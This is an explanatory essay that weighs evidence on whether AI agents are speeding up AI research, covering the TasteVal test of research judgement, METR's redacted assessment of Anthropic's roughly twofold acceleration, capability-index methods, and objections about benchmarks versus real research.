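Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, changed his forecast partly because of TasteVal. In May 2026 he gave a 30% chance that an AI system would train a more powerful successor without human involvement by 2027, and a roughly 60% chance that one would by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. In October he wrote that he now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028. His other main reason was a run of mathematical results that looked creative to him, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He had earlier called creativity the key variable and said AI had not yet shown it in a major way.

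TasteVal supports only part of this. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) points out that the models did not have to choose a problem worth studying or train a successor. Jaffe and Sherburn also used another AI model to sort 540 of the models' final solutions by originality. Some followed a known recipe, some combined known parts and some altered a part, but none contained a part that was new to the literature. Nor did about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. The argument from creativity therefore depends on the mathematical results, and in mathematics a model can use a proof checker to find out whether it has succeeded.

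Jaffe and Sherburn also apply their result to the feedback condition that Cunningham and colleagues proposed, in which better models must speed up research enough to sustain further progress. Cunningham's team had not included improvements in choosing experiments. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, the TasteVal trend would be enough to sustain progress for most plausible values of the other quantities. If a third of the money still went to human researchers, the trend would be enough only for the more favorable values. These conclusions assume that skill on eight small tasks grows at the same rate as skill in a company's own research.

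### What researchers say about the ideas

Many researchers expect judgement to follow from skill at coding. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI first helps with programming, then works more independently and finally makes discoveries. One company researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies were.

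The shadow evaluations are evidence against the "almost". Less than a year after the interviews, agents did all the coding for two research projects, and both papers failed. The interview sample may also lean toward people who believe in AI that improves itself. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited some of them because they had published on the idea, though others were critics of it.

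OpenAI's staff credited people with nearly all the central ideas behind the company's recent models, although agents were writing much of its research code. This is weaker evidence of what the newest agents could do, because some of those ideas may date from a time when agents were much less capable. People may also take too much credit for ideas they developed in conversation with a model.

### Searching instead of judging

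If experiments take little enough time and compute, perhaps nobody needs to choose well among them. An agent can try everything and keep what works, as autoresearch does with small models.

But the number of possibilities grows faster than any supply of processors. Karpathy's agent found 20 changes that helped, and testing every combination of them would take about a million (2²⁰) five-minute runs, or about ten years on one processor. The agent skipped nearly all of these combinations by testing changes one after another, so even a simple search depends on somebody's judgement about what to leave out.

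TasteVal gives an idea of how much processor time weak judgement wastes. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, tended to find one working solution and then spend the rest of its time trying different settings for it. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that an expert needed about 7% of o1's processor time, or less than three hours out of 40, to do as well. In another comparison, when they let Opus 4.8 do its own coding, it made about three times as many training runs within the same budget but did no better, with a compute multiplier of 0.80 instead of 0.84.

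Spending more time reasoning may help more than running more experiments. When Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning between experiments, it began to write down numerical predictions in advance and list the conditions under which it would stop a run. Its efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the margin of error is wide enough that there may have been no improvement.

Search partly replaces judgement when a trial takes minutes and the score is trustworthy. The shadow evaluations had no trustworthy score, and the Opus 4.8 agents stopped with money left for more experiments.

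### Learning judgement from past experiments

Human researchers acquire judgement by seeing many experiments succeed and fail. AI companies have records of a great many experiments, and a model could learn at least some of this judgement from them. Whether an idea is worth pursuing depends partly on what an experiment would show, and a model's predictions of that can be checked against the results of finished experiments.

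Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well current models make such predictions without special training. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their own tests, given each experiment's description and the earlier results. They divided the error by the typical change between one score and the next. Guessing that the last score would recur gives an error of 0.608, and random variation between runs makes an error below about 0.211 impossible. The best models have closed half of the gap between those two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it around October 2030. A model that predicts well can skip experiments with predictable outcomes, which would save the most on large and expensive runs.

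The records contain only experiments that somebody thought worth running, and they show what happened to the loss but not whether the question was worth the effort. More data of the same kind won't fill these gaps. A company needs another signal to judge which questions are worth studying, and the available ones are poor. *TastyBench*, a test from December 2025, uses how quickly a paper collects citations, which also depends on fashion and on who wrote it. *TASTE* uses the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Fable 5, matched their preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, a sample so small that the result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

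A company could train a model to do better on such a test, but the skill might not carry over. In the online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter who appears to be one of its authors argues that models would probably be much stronger already if practice on one hard-to-verify research test easily improved their performance on others.

The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations offer another possible signal. They rejected both of the agents' papers for many of the right reasons, and if they can tell good research from bad, a company could use their verdicts as rewards. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts. An easy first test would be to give the same reviewers a mix of the agents' papers and the original authors' papers.

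### Open-ended work as the test

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the shadow evaluations, regard open-ended questions as the real test of whether AI can take over AI research (*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, AI as Normal Technology). They expect fast progress wherever a program can measure success, such as in making existing models cheaper to run. They don't think higher scores on such tasks will lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress, because researchers also have to recognize dead ends, start over and consider unusual approaches. They also expect bottlenecks that nobody has noticed yet. Good training environments, for example, turned out to matter only once companies had got far enough to need them.

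Narayanan and Kapoor say they have a known position in this debate, and they brought in collaborators who disagree with them. Narayanan and Kapoor see a lack of creativity in the agents' logs, but some of the collaborators think the agents got locked into an early belief and could not use the feedback they received. Which reading is right affects how long the problem will last, since a company might fix the second with better training or a better agent program.

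The larger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on open-ended work, which Narayanan and Kapoor say remains to be seen. TasteVal contains a hint that the share could be smaller than they suppose. Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted the human experts' solutions by originality. About 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% altered one, so the experts invented nothing either. People with 40 hours of processor time and a fixed goal may have no reason to invent, and the tasks give little information about where the problems came from. But if most improvements to leading models come from work like the experts', agents could take over much of the research without passing a shadow evaluation.

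To answer this, an AI company could list the changes between its newest model and the one it sold two years earlier, and estimate how much each contributed. It could then check whether any score available when each change was first proposed would have identified it as useful.

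## Whether AI companies are in fact progressing faster

If machine learning research is unusually easy to automate, companies that use agents heavily should by now be improving their models faster than before. Anthropic is the best-documented case because it let outsiders examine its internal records.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and what might stop it. METR published the results on November 5 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but its team used Anthropic's models for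 free, mostly to analyze data.

The team held about fifteen interviews and saw staff surveys, benchmark scores for unreleased models, and records of training compute, headcount, code output and spending on agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR had reason to expect little acceleration, because ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Progress has also depended heavily on growth in compute, so a large speed-up would need a large increase in something else.

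### How the index works

The main evidence is the growth of Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indices combine benchmark scores using item response theory, a method that test designers developed to compare people who had answered different questions. In a common form of it, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer searches for the values of c, d and a that best reproduce all the known scores.

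On a benchmark with d = 150 and a = 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 73%, one at 180 should score 95%, and one at 190 should score 98%. This benchmark hardly separates the two strongest models, so estimating their capabilities accurately requires harder benchmarks.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index draws on more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores per model. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the two indices are not directly comparable.

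To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two straight lines that meet at a break date t₀:

index = k + s₁(t − t₀) before the break, and k + s₂(t − t₀) after it

Here k is the index at the break, and s₁ and s₂ are the rates of growth before and after it, in points per year. With the break in October 2025, METR estimates the acceleration, s₂/s₁, at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew the chart gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which, divided by 1.9, implies an earlier rate of about 15.

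### How firm the estimate is

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the data. Across other reasonable analyses, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR gives for this drop. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been understated, which would make the estimate of 1.9 too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, so the rivals' scores would be a poor guide to how fast Anthropic improved.

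The first explanation has some support. Naam writes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. A company that starts behind can improve quickly without help from agents by adopting methods that others have shown to work.

Fitting two straight lines to the data can also make a single jump look like a faster trend. Suppose an index rises steadily by 15 points a year, and a company then releases a larger type of model that adds 8 points at once. The index rises 23 points that year, about 1.5 times the usual rate, but will rise only 15 the next year unless there is another jump. Claude Mythos Preview may have been such a jump. As thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, with only the public models, one can argue that progress jumped at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument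 is hard to defend when unreleased models are included. Including more of them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 times, the figure in an Anthropic system card, to 1.9 times. dprkay found that the points also fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, which is still a real acceleration, though a smaller one.

The index also mostly covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Reinforcement learning works best on gradable tasks, so an index made of them may rise faster than a company's ability to do research.

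An earlier speed-up shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. Epoch AI tested whether four measures accelerated around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Three did, but the fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, did not, possibly because companies had not trained their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change. Agents could do little research at the time, so a faster-rising index is not by itself evidence that AI is doing the research.

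### How much of it AI caused

METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If 80% of the extra 0.9 came from AI, Anthropic's progress without AI would be about 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old rate.

The team is confident that the growth of training compute, the usual explanation for faster progress, did not speed up. The remaining explanations include AI assistance, more staff and more compute for experiments, and interviews and surveys pointed to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, in informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months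 earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

Such reports are hard to interpret, as METR acknowledges. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded. OpenAI's staff would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their agents, which implies that agents multiply labor by about 1.7 rather than 12.

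Code output is a less subjective measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive. He assumes the new code is as good and concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

More productive researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor, because they also need compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

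rate of progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labor, human and AI together, and C is research compute. With compute fixed, 12 times the labor would give 12^0.55, or 3.9, times the progress. Since the index rose only about twice as fast, either the staff exaggerate, or much of the effect has yet to reach the benchmarks, or labor counts for less than the model assumes. Doubling the rate through labor alone would take a 3.5-fold increase.

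Tadepalli mainly argues that a company with more productive researchers has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Doubling both labor and research compute doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labor alone raises it only 1.46 times. He estimates that accounting for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can expand its experiments while its training runs grow at the usual pace. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who similarly find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

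This disagreement is partly about what counts as caused by AI. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because agents had more experiments to run, then the agents led to all of the gain, although they could not have achieved it alone. The gain from agents when compute stays fixed is a better measure of how easily the research can be automated, and it is below 1.9 on all of these accounts.

### Bottlenecks over the next year

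METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress within twelve months, and it did not observe strong diminishing returns. Anthropic could apparently put more AI work into its research and keep getting results.

This is weaker than a finding that no bottleneck exists. METR changed its view of the individual bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't examine the reasoning.

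A doubling is also too small to settle the dispute about compute and labor. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labor could at most double research output. Given its results so far, Anthropic could therefore be close to the limit or far from it. A further doubling with the same growth in compute would be much stronger evidence.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far. If that continues, the time people need to direct and check the work could become the bottleneck, which is not one of the four limits in METR's finding.

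### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report. METR could reveal only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the conclusions depended on the missing material, which they did. The team submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence the team had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's reading of it.

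Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research. He promised a report with Anthropic's analysis "in the coming weeks".

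The public and private versions of an earlier document, Anthropic's August risk report, described the speed-up from AI differently. The public version called it significant but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a speed-up of more than two times was plausible. From the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

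### Other companies and other measures

Anthropic also has an automation index, according to which Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they might overrate work that resembles their own. One way to check would be to have experienced researchers rate a random sample.

If the 26% of work that Claude led would otherwise have taken 26% of working time, and Claude did it in no time, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the pace, Claude would also have to save a lot of time on work that people still lead, which is consistent with what Anthropic's staff told METR.

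thezvi quotes Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, who extended this trend and found that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with near full automation plausible by the end of that year. But the result depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 51% six months later, while an S-shaped (logistic) curve through the same points reaches 92%. Automation could also stall at the tasks that are hardest to check.

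OpenAI's internal capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year. Epoch AI reports that the best public models have improved by 14 points a year since September 2024, measured on a different index. Points on the two indices may not be equivalent, so these rates don't establish that OpenAI is progressing about 17% faster than the public frontier. Neither rate shows whether progress has sped up, because that would require an earlier rate on the same index.

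Epoch AI says the frontier rose linearly over this period. That seems to conflict with a doubling at Anthropic, but Epoch AI's trend covers only public models, while unreleased models also shaped METR's estimate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these unreleased models between July and October 2026. If Anthropic started behind the frontier, it could also speed up for a while without moving it.

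Future releases should help to settle this. If progress has sped up 1.9 times, the frontier will rise about 27 points in a year instead of 14. That difference should be easy to see, because the 90% confidence intervals for individual models on Epoch AI's index are often only 3 to 5 points wide. If the public frontier is still rising at 14 points a year by late 2027, Anthropic's doubling was probably temporary, a result of catching up, or specific to its own index.

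Other companies have not regularly published comparable figures. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research institute RAND (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), finds no systematic reporting on what share of their work companies have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much model improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. The paper concludes that it is unclear how much AI accelerates the work, and finds that no system companies have disclosed sets its own research agenda.

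### Naam's objection

Naam argues that benchmarks make agents look far more capable than they are in real research. Besides the 33-fold gap at OpenAI, he finds a 41-fold gap at Google, where agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes. He also argues that the gap is growing, because the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could handle rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecasters had projected.

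In a January note on the limits of its time horizons, METR (2026) acknowledges that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. This could favor the kinds of task on which models improve quickly.

A constant gap would not affect the rate of progress, however. If real horizons were always 1/33 of benchmark horizons, the two would double equally often, and real horizons would lag by about five doublings (log₂ 33). So the growth of the gap is the stronger part of Naam's objection, and it depends heavily on the 80% threshold.

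OpenAI's success rates for tasks of two to four and four to eight hours make it possible to check this roughly. Suppose that the odds of success fall by a fixed factor each time a task doubles in length, and treat the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The task lengths that agents could handle are then:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
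| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |

The horizon at 80% reliability barely changed, while the horizon at 50% grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months. Each column is based on only two data points, and all but the last figure are extrapolations to shorter tasks than the data cover. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. Even so, the same success rates can imply very slow or quite fast progress, depending on how reliable an agent has to be.

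The success rate an agent needs depends on how long its work takes to check. A researcher who can test a result in a minute can use an agent that fails half the time, but if checking takes an afternoon, even an 80% success rate may be too low.

The best answer to Naam is that agents can speed up research without finishing long tasks alone. An agent that writes most of an experiment's code and then needs help has not finished the task alone, but it may have saved its user half a day. Anthropic's staff attribute most of their speed-up to this kind of help. Short horizons at OpenAI are therefore compatible with faster progress at Anthropic, but they are evidence against forecasts that agents will soon run long projects unsupervised.

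Naam also objects that the public can't weigh Anthropic's evidence properly because the company publishes much less detail than OpenAI. Newer tests may not fill that gap. After evaluating public models for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' AI R&D skills are also getting harder to measure.

### No second science to compare

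If METR is right, agents have substantially sped up machine learning research at one company. No comparable measurement exists for another science, so it is unclear whether agents have helped there more than they would elsewhere. A biology laboratory that used agents as heavily might also have doubled its pace.

The shortage of measurements is partly a result of how the fields work. AI companies score every model on hundreds of benchmarks, so they can compare this year's progress with last year's, whereas biologists have no comparable measure. If agents helped a drug company choose better molecules in 2026, the benefit might not appear in successful trials until the 2030s, and anyone surveying the field in 2027 would wrongly conclude that AI had achieved little.

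A fairer study would use intermediate results. Drug companies could compare how long it takes to get from a chosen protein to a molecule ready for animal tests, with and without agents. Materials scientists could count compounds that an independent laboratory confirms. Within each field, the organizers would assign agents at random to half of the teams and spend the same amount on agents per researcher. They would also have to keep laboratory capacity and experiment compute fixed to avoid the problem Tadepalli raises about Anthropic.

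Even then, the gains would be measured in different units. In mathematics, the number of new formally verified theorems would probably have risen far more than twofold in 2026. But many of those theorems may be of little interest, and a minor lemma would count as much as the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's index has a similar weakness, since a rise in points doesn't show how much the new abilities matter. Comparing fields would require experts to judge how important the results are, without knowing which teams had used agents.
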